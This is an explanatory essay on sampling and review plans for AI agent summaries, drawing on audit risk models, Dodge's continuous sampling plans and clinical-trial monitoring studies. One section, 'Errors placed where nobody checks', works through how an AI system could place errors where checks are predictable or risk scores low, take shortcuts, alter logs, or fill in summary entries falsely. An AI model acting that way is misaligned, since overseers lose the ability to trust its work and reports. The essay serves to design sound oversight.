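A team that already tests its agents' work may need to read less of it. Financial auditors make this adjustment with the audit risk model. PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) defines its three parts. *Inherent risk* is how prone an account is to serious error before any controls. *Control risk* is the risk that the company's own controls will not prevent or catch the error in time, and *detection risk* is the risk that the auditor's procedures will miss it. The traditional formula is

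audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

When the other two risks are high, the auditor has to reduce detection risk, for example by checking a larger sample.

Suppose a team can accept a decisive error in 0.25% of its summaries. In the invented batch the inherent risk is 0.5%, so without other safeguards the reviewer has to catch half of the errors. With d = 0.5, that means reading all 2,000 runs. If an automatic test catches 20% of the errors first, the reviewer needs to read only 75% of the runs. If the test catches half of the errors, the reviewer doesn't need to read any runs, according to the formula.

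That last conclusion is risky because the formula multiplies averages. Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000) gives the example of two firms that have identical controls but different inherent risk. The auditor should assign the inherently riskier firm a higher control risk, because the same controls are more likely to fail there. Messier and Austen (2000), in *Research Summary 2*, asked 124 senior auditors and managers to assess eight cases and found that their ratings of inherent and control risk rose together. The auditors seemed to allow for this connection, which a team ignores if it simply multiplies two measured rates.

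AI checks are likely to have the same problem, since a task that confuses an agent may also confuse the model that checks it. Suppose half of the runs are easy, with an error rate of 0.1%, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.9%. The automatic test misses 10% of the errors in easy runs and 90% in hard ones. The averages are still 0.5% and 50%, and their product is 0.25%. But the true share of runs with an uncaught error is

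(0.1% × 10% + 0.9% × 90%) / 2 = 0.41%.

A team should therefore measure how many errors its automatic test misses among the riskiest runs, not just on average.

The product can also mislead after a clean check. Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, points out that it gives the chance that an error exists and every check misses it. An auditor who has found nothing wants to know how likely an error is given that result, which is

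product / (product + 1 − inherent risk).

In Leslie's example, internal controls miss 30% of errors, a review of unusual figures misses 40%, and detailed tests miss 25%. If the inherent risk is 75%, multiplying it by these three miss rates gives 2.25%, but the true risk after a clean audit is 8.26%. If the inherent risk is 5%, the two figures are almost the same, at 0.15% and 0.16%.

The correction therefore hardly matters for a single run with a 0.5% chance of error, but it matters for a whole batch. The reviewer in an earlier example thought the batch contained either ten decisive errors or none. If that reviewer starts out 90% sure there are ten, the product for 100 random readings is 54%, but the probability of ten errors after a clean sample is 84%.

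A safeguard also provides little assurance if nobody acts on its warnings. In 31% of the 95 failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something flagged a deviation, but no response removed the error. The study left out successful runs, in which a warning might have helped, so it can't show how often warnings work. It does suggest that a team should count how many errors its safeguards stop rather than how many warnings they raise.

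### Review rates for a fixed target

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much human review different agents would need to reach the same reliability. They gave 16 agent systems 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The researchers accepted verdicts above a confidence threshold and sent the rest to human review.

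If e is the share sent to review, a the accuracy of the accepted verdicts and h the success rate of human review, the reliability of the whole process is

(1 − e) × a + e × h.

Chatrath and colleagues chose each agent's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. An agent passed only if the 95% lower confidence limit on its reliability was at least 76%.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
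|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to human review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest human success rate at which the agent still passes | 80.5% | 67.7% |

GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review than Sonnet 5, despite almost identical accuracy, because its confidence was worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The reported figures imply that about 84% of Sonnet 5's accepted verdicts were correct, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's. A team that sets its checking rate from an agent's benchmark score alone could therefore check too much or too little.

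The exact size of the gap is less reliable because some agents used only a few confidence values, so the researchers could not always set a threshold close to the target. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide. But Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases and MiniMax on only 33.9%, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold sent far more cases to review than the target required.

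Chatrath and colleagues also assumed, without measuring it, that human review succeeds 90% of the time. If the true figure were 75%, Sonnet 5 would still pass but GPT-5.4 would not. The assumption also limits every agent to at most 90% reliability. In the invented batch, 99.5% of the summaries are sound, which is far above that limit, so the study offers little evidence about how much reading it takes to catch rare errors.

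### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

A fixed rate responds slowly when an agent gets worse. In 1943 Harold Dodge proposed a plan for production lines that raises and lowers the rate automatically. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes the original version, called CSP-1. Applied to agent runs, it works as follows:

1. Read every run until i runs in a row contain no decisive error.
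2. Then read only a random fraction f of the runs.
3. On finding a decisive error, correct it and return to step 1.

If errors are independent and the error rate is constant, the average share of runs read is

F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i).

The *average outgoing quality* is the error rate that remains after the reviewer has corrected every error found. If the reviewer notices every error, it is

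AOQ = p × (1 − F).

Suppose i = 100 and f = 5%. At an error rate of 0.5%, (1 − p)^i is 0.606 and F is 8.0%, so 0.46% of the summaries still contain an error after checking. The next table gives the results at other error rates. For d = 0.5, the calculation replaces p with p × d in the formula for F, and the remaining error rate becomes p × (1 − d × F).

| Error rate before checks | Share read, d = 1 | Error rate after checks, d = 1 | Share read, d = 0.5 | Error rate after checks, d = 0.5 |
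|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.0% | 0.46% | 6.3% | 0.48% |
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.87% | 8.0% | 0.96% |
| 2.5% | 39.8% | 1.50% | 15.6% | 2.30% |
| 5% | 89.9% | 0.51% | 39.8% | 4.00% |

With a perfect reviewer, the error rate after checks never exceeds about 1.5%, because a very poor agent keeps the reviewer in step 1. Quality engineers call this maximum the *average outgoing quality limit*. The limit doesn't hold if the reviewer misses half of the errors. That reviewer returns to sampling too early and overlooks errors even during full reading, so an agent with a 5% error rate still has a 4% error rate after checks.

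The plan also takes many readings to start. At an error rate of 0.5%, a perfect reviewer needs an average of 130 readings to get 100 clean ones in a row, which already exceeds the 100-hour budget. In the long term, reading 8% of the runs means 160 readings per 2,000 runs. A lower f would require fewer readings but delay the response to a change.

If the error rate jumps while the reviewer is sampling 5% of the runs, an average of 19 bad runs go unread before the reviewer reads one. If the reviewer notices only half of the bad runs they read (d = 0.5), an average of 39 pass before they notice one. These averages don't depend on the size of the jump, because a higher error rate brings both the missed errors and the detection sooner. A team that can't tolerate 39 bad summaries after a faulty update should go back to reading every run at each update instead of waiting for an error.

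Hryniewicz considers the abrupt switch to full inspection the plan's weakest point, because a single error can disrupt everyone's schedule. Dodge and Torrey later proposed two gentler versions. Under CSP-2, the inspector returns to full inspection only if a second bad item appears soon after the first, usually within the next i inspected items. This tolerates isolated errors but protects less well against a sudden drop in quality. Under CSP-3, the inspector therefore also checks the four items immediately after the first bad one and returns to full inspection if any of them is bad. CSP-3 seems the better model for agent runs, where one faulty tool can spoil several in a row.

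### Stopping early and responding to an error

Reading a batch in stages can save time, and the simplest way to do this is *double sampling*. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter of an online textbook, compares two plans for a lot of 1,000 items. Under the single plan, the inspector checks 134 items and accepts the lot if at most three are bad. Under the double plan, the inspector first checks 88 items, accepts the lot if at most one is bad, and rejects it if at least four are. If two or three are bad, the inspector checks 88 more and accepts the lot if at most four of the 176 are bad.

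Both plans accept a lot about 8% of the time when 5% of its items are bad. The double plan needs fewer checks on average, about 106 if 1% of the items are bad, because the first sample is often enough to decide. But the inspector sometimes has to check 176 items.

In the invented batch, a reviewer with d = 0.5 could read 100 random runs and switch to full reading after noticing two errors. This would raise a false alarm 2.6% of the time at the normal error rate of 0.5%, and trigger full reading 72% of the time if the rate rose to 5%. Alternatively, the reviewer could read 50 runs, stop if they noticed no errors, and read 50 more if they noticed one. They would still switch to full reading after noticing two errors in total. At the normal rate, this plan takes an average of 56 runs and raises a false alarm 2.0% of the time, but it catches a rise to 5% only 62% of the time. These figures hold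 only if the reviewer fixes the rules in advance.

A single decisive error is weak evidence that the error rate has risen, but it can reveal a fault that affects other runs. The PCAOB requires auditors to consider the nature and cause of each error in a sample as well as scaling up the total. If they find more errors than their risk assessments allowed for, they have to revise those assessments and consider changing other tests that relied on them. A reviewer of agent runs could respond in a similar way:

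1. Stop the decision that relied on the bad summary.
2. Use the log to find out how the error arose.
3. Find other runs with the same possible cause, such as the same tool, task type or model version, and read them even if their risk scores are low.
4. Estimate the total number of errors from the random sample and adjust the checking rate for the rest of the batch.

The break-even rule applies to the third step. Suppose the error came from a payment tool that agents used in 60 runs, and the reviewer suspects that 10% of those runs are wrong. Reading one of them is worth the cost if an error would cost more than $2,000. For a random run, the threshold is $40,000. In the fourth step, noticing one error in 100 random readings gives an estimate of 20 errors in the batch, or 40 if d = 0.5. The true number is ten, so such an estimate justifies further checks but not a firm conclusion.

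### Errors that come in clusters

Dodge's formulas assume that every item has the same chance of being bad, independently of the others. Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959) call this statistical control in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*. Agent runs can easily violate this assumption, because a new model version may introduce the same fault into hundreds of runs and some types of task may cause far more errors than others.

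Clustering affects the detection rate when the reviewer selects whole groups, but not when they take a simple random sample from a finished batch. Suppose the invented batch comes from 20 afternoons of 100 runs each, and all ten errors occurred on the same afternoon. A reviewer who reads every run from one random afternoon has a 5% chance of finding any errors. Reading five random runs from each afternoon takes the same time and raises the chance to 42%. Both figures assume d = 1.

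The *design effect* measures how much information a reviewer loses by reading similar items together. If the reviewer reads m items from each cluster, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between errors in the same cluster. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the items in a cluster are always all right or all wrong. Dividing the number of readings by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

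| How the reviewer spreads 100 readings | ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Approximate upper limit on the error rate after clean readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 from each of 100 clusters | any | 1 | 100 | 3% |
| 5 from each of 20 clusters | 0.1 | 1.4 | 71 | 4% |
| 10 from each of 10 clusters | 0.1 | 1.9 | 53 | 6% |
| 10 from each of 10 clusters | 0.5 | 5.5 | 18 | 17% |

The last column applies the rule of three to the effective sample size. The result is approximate, especially with a few large clusters, and the reviewer usually has to estimate ρ from earlier batches. Chatrath and colleagues recommend calculating confidence limits at the level of the patient, customer or site when cases are clustered, and warn against counting repeated runs of the same task as independent cases.

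Predictions about future runs need more caution. If all 100 readings come from one model version, they provide little evidence about the next version, even if the reviewer chose them at random. After an update, the team should treat the error rate as unknown again.

### Errors placed where nobody checks

We have assumed so far that errors occur regardless of the checking plan. But a person who wants to hide something will put it where nobody is likely to look. An AI system could produce a similar pattern without intending to if its training rewarded errors that escaped the checks.

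Dodge's plan is vulnerable because its phases are predictable. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still limits the average error rate without statistical control, but the limit is higher. White (1965), as summarised by Hryniewicz, showed that this limit is the error rate an all-knowing "evil demon" would cause by trying to outsmart the inspector. With i = 100 and f = 5%, the demon supplies 100 perfect runs during full reading, then only bad ones once sampling starts. On average, 19 bad runs go unread before the reviewer catches the twentieth. The error rate after checks is 19 out of every 120 runs, or 15.8%, compared with a limit of 1.5% under statistical control.

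Random selection protects against this kind of timing in a finished batch. Rivest designed his election-audit formulas for an adversary who corrupts as few items as possible. As with clustering, the positions of the errors don't affect a random sample's chance of including one, provided the adversary couldn't predict the sample. If the reviewer always reads every twentieth run, an adversary who knows this can reduce that chance to zero. The same is true if the reviewer reads only runs with high risk scores and the adversary knows how to keep a score low.

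Game theory also explains why the all-or-none rule fails when the producer is strategic. As with the training rewards described earlier, shortcuts stop benefiting the producer only when the reading rate is above B / (d × G), where B is the gain from an unnoticed shortcut and G is the penalty for getting caught.

If the reviewer reads everything and G is large enough, the producer stops taking shortcuts. The reviewer then finds nothing and is tempted to stop reading, which makes shortcuts worthwhile again. In the usual equilibrium of this *inspection game*, the reviewer reads with probability B / (d × G) and the producer takes shortcuts at the break-even rate, c / (d × L). In the invented batch, the break-even rate is 0.5% for a loss of $40,000. A reviewer who can commit to a slightly higher reading rate does better, because the producer then has no reason to take shortcuts. The reviewer must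 keep to that rate even after many clean readings.

When some errors would do more harm than others, the reviewer should read the high-stakes runs more often without ignoring the rest. Suppose an error could cost $100,000 in each of 50 runs and $20,000 in each of the other 1,950, and the adversary can place one error anywhere. With d = 1, reading 5% of all runs at random leaves an expected loss of up to $95,000. The best plan for the same 100 readings is to read about 81% of the high-stakes runs and 3% of the others. The expected loss is then about $19,400 whichever kind of run the adversary chooses.

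The adversary gains no advantage from knowing these percentages, as long as the individual choices remain secret. A team should therefore draw the sample only after the agents have finished their work and can no longer change the logs, using random numbers that the agents cannot access.

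## The strategies compared on one budget

The reviewer of the invented batch has 100 hours to look for ten decisive errors, three false claims and seven omissions, in 2,000 runs. The reviewer could spend the time in any of these ways:

- Read 100 random runs in full.
- Read the 100 runs with the highest risk scores in full.
- Do 2,000 span checks, covering a random quarter of the cited claims.
- Read the 80 riskiest runs in full, plus 20 drawn at random from the other 1,920.

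Two of these plans depend on a risk score, and the reviewer may not know how good it is, so the table shows both plans with a useful score and with a blind one, which ranks none of the errors near the top. A blind score is plausible because a score unrelated to the errors would leave all ten out of the top 100 about 60% of the time.

The last five rows each change one assumption.

| Plan | Assumption | Errors found on average, d = 1 | Chance of at least one, d = 1 | Errors found on average, d = 0.5 | Chance of at least one, d = 0.5 |
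|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random readings | An hour each | 0.50 | 40% | 0.25 | 22% |
| 100 riskiest runs | They contain four errors | 4.00 | 100% | 2.00 | 94% |
| 100 riskiest runs | They contain none | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2,000 random span checks | Three false claims in the batch | 0.75 | 58% | 0.38 | 33% |
| 80 riskiest and 20 random | The 80 contain three errors | 3.07 | 100% | 1.54 | 88% |
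| 80 riskiest and 20 random | The 80 contain none | 0.10 | 10% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 100 riskiest runs | They contain one error | 1.00 | 100% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2,000 span checks, one per summary | The reviewer picks the false claim 60% of the time | 1.80 | 94% | 0.90 | 66% |
| 2,000 random span checks | One false claim, nine omissions | 0.25 | 25% | 0.13 | 13% |
| 2,000 random span checks | Seven false claims, three omissions | 1.75 | 87% | 0.88 | 61% |
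| 300 random readings | 20 minutes each | 1.50 | 80% | 0.75 | 54% |

With a useful score, reading the riskiest runs finds eight times as many errors as random reading. It is also the plan least likely to find nothing when the reviewer is inattentive. Halving d halves the average number of errors found under every plan, but a reviewer who reads four bad runs would have to miss the errors in all four to find none.

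Random span checks beat random full readings on both measures, but they find no omissions.

### What 20 random readings add

Replacing 20 of the targeted readings with random ones costs the reviewer almost one error per batch if the score works. If the score is blind, the random readings are the only ones that can reveal it. They include at least one of the ten errors in about 10% of batches. Over ten such batches, the chance that this happens at least once is

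1 − 0.9^10 = 65%.

With d = 0.5, the chance is 5% for one batch and 41% for ten.

A reviewer who reads only the riskiest runs would find no errors in any of the ten batches and would probably conclude that the summariser had become very reliable, even though the batches would contain 100 decisive errors.

If a score picks up only false claims, like the one described earlier, its flaw is harder to notice because the reviewer still finds three errors in every batch. The 20 random readings would include an omission in only 7% of batches, and the chance of including at least one over ten batches is 52%. A team that can't wait ten batches therefore needs a larger reserve of random readings.

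### When the ranking changes

Whether to choose the riskiest runs over the other plans depends on how much the reviewer trusts the score. Suppose the score works with probability w, in which case the top 100 runs contain four errors, and that otherwise they contain none. With d = 1, reading them finds 4w errors on average. That is more than random reading if w is above 12.5%, and more than random span checks if w is above 19%.

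The chance that checking the riskiest runs finds at least one error is w. By that measure, it beats random reading only if w is above 40%, and random span checks only if w is above 58%. With d = 0.5, these thresholds fall to 24% and 35%. So a reviewer who wants to remove as many errors as possible should be willing to use a doubtful score, but one who mainly wants to know whether the batch contains any errors should not.

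Mixing in random readings is a modest hedge. At w = 50%, the mixed plan finds fewer errors on average than reading the 100 riskiest runs (1.6 compared with 2.0), but it is slightly more likely to find at least one (55% compared with 50%).

If the reviewer can pick the false claim 60% of the time, reading the riskiest runs finds more errors than span checks only if the score is at least 45% likely to work. But random full readings find more errors than random span checks if the batch contains only one false claim, or if the logs are short enough that a full reading takes less than 40 minutes.

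Sensitivity may also differ between plans. In a span check, the reviewer answers a specific question about a short passage, so d could be higher than for a long log. If d were 0.8 for span checks and 0.5 for full readings, random span checks would find 0.6 errors on average and random readings would find 0.25.

The choice of strategy matters least when errors are common. If 5% of the runs were wrong, 100 random readings would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one error. The best field evidence on full and partial checking comes from a setting where the error rate was even higher.

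### Full and reduced checking in clinical trials

Hospitals in a clinical trial copy facts from patients' medical files onto the trial's forms. Monitors then visit the hospitals and compare the forms with the files, a check known as *source data verification*. Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, cite estimates that this check accounts for 25–40% of a trial's total cost, so researchers have good reason to test whether monitors could do less.

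The strongest test is a German study called ADAMON, reported in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017). The researchers randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials, all low or intermediate risk, to full or reduced checking. At the full-checking sites, monitors verified all data for every patient. At the others, they checked every patient's consent form but verified other key data for only 20% of patients, or 50% at sites with noticeable problems. In the intermediate-risk trials, they also verified all data for one patient per site to catch systematic errors.

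Independent auditors then examined the files of 1,618 patients without knowing how the monitors had checked each site. They looked for major faults that the monitors' work had left in place, such as an ineligible patient or an unreported side effect. They found at least one in 64.2% of patients at the full-checking sites and 59.2% at the reduced-checking sites. After adjustment for differences between trials and sites, the rates were almost the same. Based on the confidence interval, full checking could have lowered the rate by at most 8.2 percentage points, although monitors had spent 2.7 times as long at the full-checking sites.

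Reduced checking also gave an accurate estimate of how common problems were. Monitors reported a problem in 62.0% of the patients they checked under the full plan and 64.1% under the reduced plan, so a sample is enough to estimate the rate of faults this common.

The result is less reassuring about rare faults. Brosteanu and colleagues had expected major faults in 5–10% of patients, and at a rate of 7% their criterion for "not inferior" would have allowed an increase to 12%. An exploratory result also favoured full checking. The auditors found 290 serious adverse events (grave medical problems during the trial) that sites had reported late or not at all. Of these, 18% were still unreported under full checking and 31% under reduced checking.

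The consent forms give a rough estimate of how much monitors notice. Monitors flagged consent problems in 432 of 1,402 patients, and the auditors found problems in another 76. If all of these problems were real and the auditors missed nothing, the monitors caught 85% of the patients with problems. That is well above the rates for people checking AI work, but the monitors knew exactly what to look for, such as a missing date beside a signature.

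A French trial, OPTIMON, had a similar design. Veeva's registry entry *Optimisation of monitoring for clinical research studies* describes a randomised comparison of standard checking with a plan based on the risk to patients, with 1,800 patients expected. Cochrane's review *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials* (2021) combined two large studies of full and risk-based checking. Major or critical findings were 1.03 times as likely with risk-based plans as with full checking (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.33). Cochrane rates this result as moderate-certainty evidence.

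Visits can still find things that remote checks miss. In START, an international HIV trial with 4,371 participants, staff at every site checked their own records, and a central team looked for anomalies in the data. One group of sites also received an annual visit. Monitors recorded a major or critical finding for 6.4% of participants at the visited sites and 3.8% at the others, but none of the missed findings seriously affected patients' safety or the trial's validity. The visits cost about $2 million. If the two groups were about the same size, that is roughly $36,000 for each additional participant with a finding, although the cost estimate is very uncertain.

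### Visits triggered by warning signs

Trial organisers also use something like a risk score. They send monitors to sites that show warning signs, such as missing forms, slow answers to queries or many departures from the protocol. Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018), in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, tested this in three UK cancer trials. They matched 42 sites that had shown these signs with 42 of similar size and age that had shown few or none, and monitors visited both groups. The study, called TEMPER, counted visits that revealed at least one major or critical problem nobody had known about.

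| Problems counted | Triggered sites | Untriggered sites |
|---|---|---|
| All | 88% | 81% |
| All except failures to renew consent | 86% | 60% |
| All except consent problems | 69% | 45% |
| Critical problems only | 36% | 19% |

The first row shows the main result, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The triggers did better once the researchers left out failures to renew consent, which were common everywhere and mostly concerned minor updates to safety information. An independent committee had recommended this analysis before seeing any results.

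If the organisers had visited only the triggered sites, they would have found serious problems at 88% of them and might have thought the triggers worked very well. Visits to the untriggered sites revealed the triggers' weakness, as the 20 random readings can in the invented batch. Almost half of the untriggered sites had a serious problem even when consent problems were excluded, so a low score did not guarantee quality.

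Only three kinds of trigger had a detectable, though modest, connection with what monitors found: slow answers to queries, protocol deviations and the trial team's "general concern" about a site. Late forms and high recruitment, both popular triggers, showed no clear value. Stenning and colleagues had taken the triggers from existing practice without testing them first, and many teams would probably choose warning signs for AI summaries the same way.

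A statistical score did much better in a small study by Knott, Valdes-Marquez and Landray (2015), *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits*. A central team searched one large trial's data for unusual patterns and flagged 12 sites. A senior monitor found problems at 11 of them, compared with two of nine comparison sites. Most of the problems were minor signs of sloppy practice. Cochrane pooled two studies of triggered visits and estimated a risk ratio of 1.83 in their favour, but the confidence interval runs from 0.51 to 6.55, so triggers could be very useful or worse than having no triggers.

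A measure of how much harm errors could do may not predict where they are. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* examined 43 academic studies that used ADAMON's risk categories and found fewer problems in the high-risk ones, perhaps because researchers had planned those more carefully. Checking high-risk studies more often could still be right, since an error there would do more harm, but a team shouldn't expect to find more errors that way.

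### What full verification corrected

Most data that monitors verify are already correct. *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) analysed 1,168 studies from 53 sponsors. Sites or data managers corrected 3.7% of entries for any reason. In the median study, source verification accounted for corrections to 1.1% of entries. The researchers worked for drug companies and a trial-software firm, which had an interest in cheaper monitoring. They also couldn't separate critical from trivial data.

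Several studies have tested whether such corrections change a trial's conclusion. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012) compared one trial's original data with a second database built after monitors had verified the data for all 533 patients. The monitors found 29 deaths missing from the original data. The estimated effect on survival stayed at 1.18 because the missing deaths were spread almost evenly between the two treatment groups.

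Verification made more difference to a secondary result, tumour response. The odds ratio in favour of the new treatment fell from 2.45 to 1.67, mostly because the two databases contained different scans. But the verified figure may not have been more accurate. The monitors found 125 scans that were missing from the original data, but overlooked 35 that were in it. They also failed to notice that four patients were ineligible, which the trial team already knew.

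To check survival, Tudur Smith and colleagues obtained dates of death from the national register for about £2,000. Verifying them at the hospitals would have cost an estimated £21,000, and the result was almost identical. When a separate record of the important outcome exists, consulting it can be a better use of time than rereading the source. For an AI agent, a bank's record of payments could serve the same purpose.

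Full verification also barely changed the main result of ICON6, a trial of an ovarian cancer drug. The organisers had planned light monitoring, but the manufacturer then wanted to use the trial to apply for a licence. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* (Embleton-Thirsk, Deane and colleagues, 2019) reports that monitors spent 594 days at the sites and raised 3,253 queries, an average of 6.7 per patient. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly the disease progressed in the two groups, remained 0.57.

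Later researchers have mostly looked for a compromise. In one study that Cochrane reviewed, verifying only selected data left about 1.5% more of the values wrong than verifying everything. Current plans often combine full and selective verification. The 2026 protocol for a trial of pain treatment, *The effect of an adjunct psychosomatic intervention on perceived pain*, requires monitors to verify all data on consent, eligibility, main outcomes and adverse events, and 20% of the rest. This is close to ranking checks by how serious an error would be.

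### From trial records to AI summaries

The trials support using a sample to learn about common faults, and testing a risk score on items it rated as safe. They offer much weaker support for doing fewer checks when the aim is to catch a rare error.

A trial's conclusion averages over hundreds of patients, so if clerks copy some dates wrongly in both treatment groups, the mistakes largely cancel out and correcting them changes little. A decision that rests on a single AI summary has no averaging to protect it. *Appendix 3 Research Design and Context Detail for Included Quantitative Articles*, a supplement to the review by Hamidi and colleagues, includes a European heart surgery registry that illustrates both effects. Verified and unverified data did not differ statistically, but the unverified data had missed seven deaths.

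Reduced checking may also have looked good partly because full checking is unreliable. Hamidi and colleagues reviewed 28 articles and found none that measured what share of all errors source verification catches. They suggest that if monitors miss many errors, less monitoring will not noticeably worsen the outcome. In the invented batch, reading every run instead of a random 5% finds 9.5 more errors if d is 1, but only 1.9 more if d is 0.2. A team that finds no difference between heavy and light checking should therefore measure d before deciding light checking is enough.

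The format of the records matters most for omissions. A clinical trial form has a field for each expected fact, so a missing test result usually leaves a blank that a program can flag without opening the patient's file. When an AI summary written in ordinary prose leaves out a failed test, there is no blank for a program to flag.

An unreported adverse event is the closest parallel in a trial to an omission from an AI summary, because a form exists only if somebody reports the event. Source checks also seem most useful for finding these events. Excluding consent problems, TEMPER's monitors graded 67 problems with the patient data as major in their own right, and 37 of these were unreported medical events or outcomes. Unreported events were also where reduced checking did worse in ADAMON. So the evidence for lighter checking is weakest for omissions, the errors that are hardest to spot in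 an AI summary.

A team could make its summaries more like trial forms by requiring an entry for each important fact, such as which files the agent did not open and whether it ran the tests after its last edit. A program could catch blank entries. An agent might still fill one in falsely, but the omission would then be a false claim, which a span check can find.

Suppose this turned four of the seven omissions in the invented batch into false claims, each contradicted by the passage it cites. If summaries still had four claims each, 2,000 random span checks would have an 87% chance of finding at least one error, up from 58%. But the extra entries would probably make summaries longer. With eight claims each, 2,000 checks would cover only one claim in eight, and the chance would be 61%. Most of the benefit would then depend on choosing the right entries to check.
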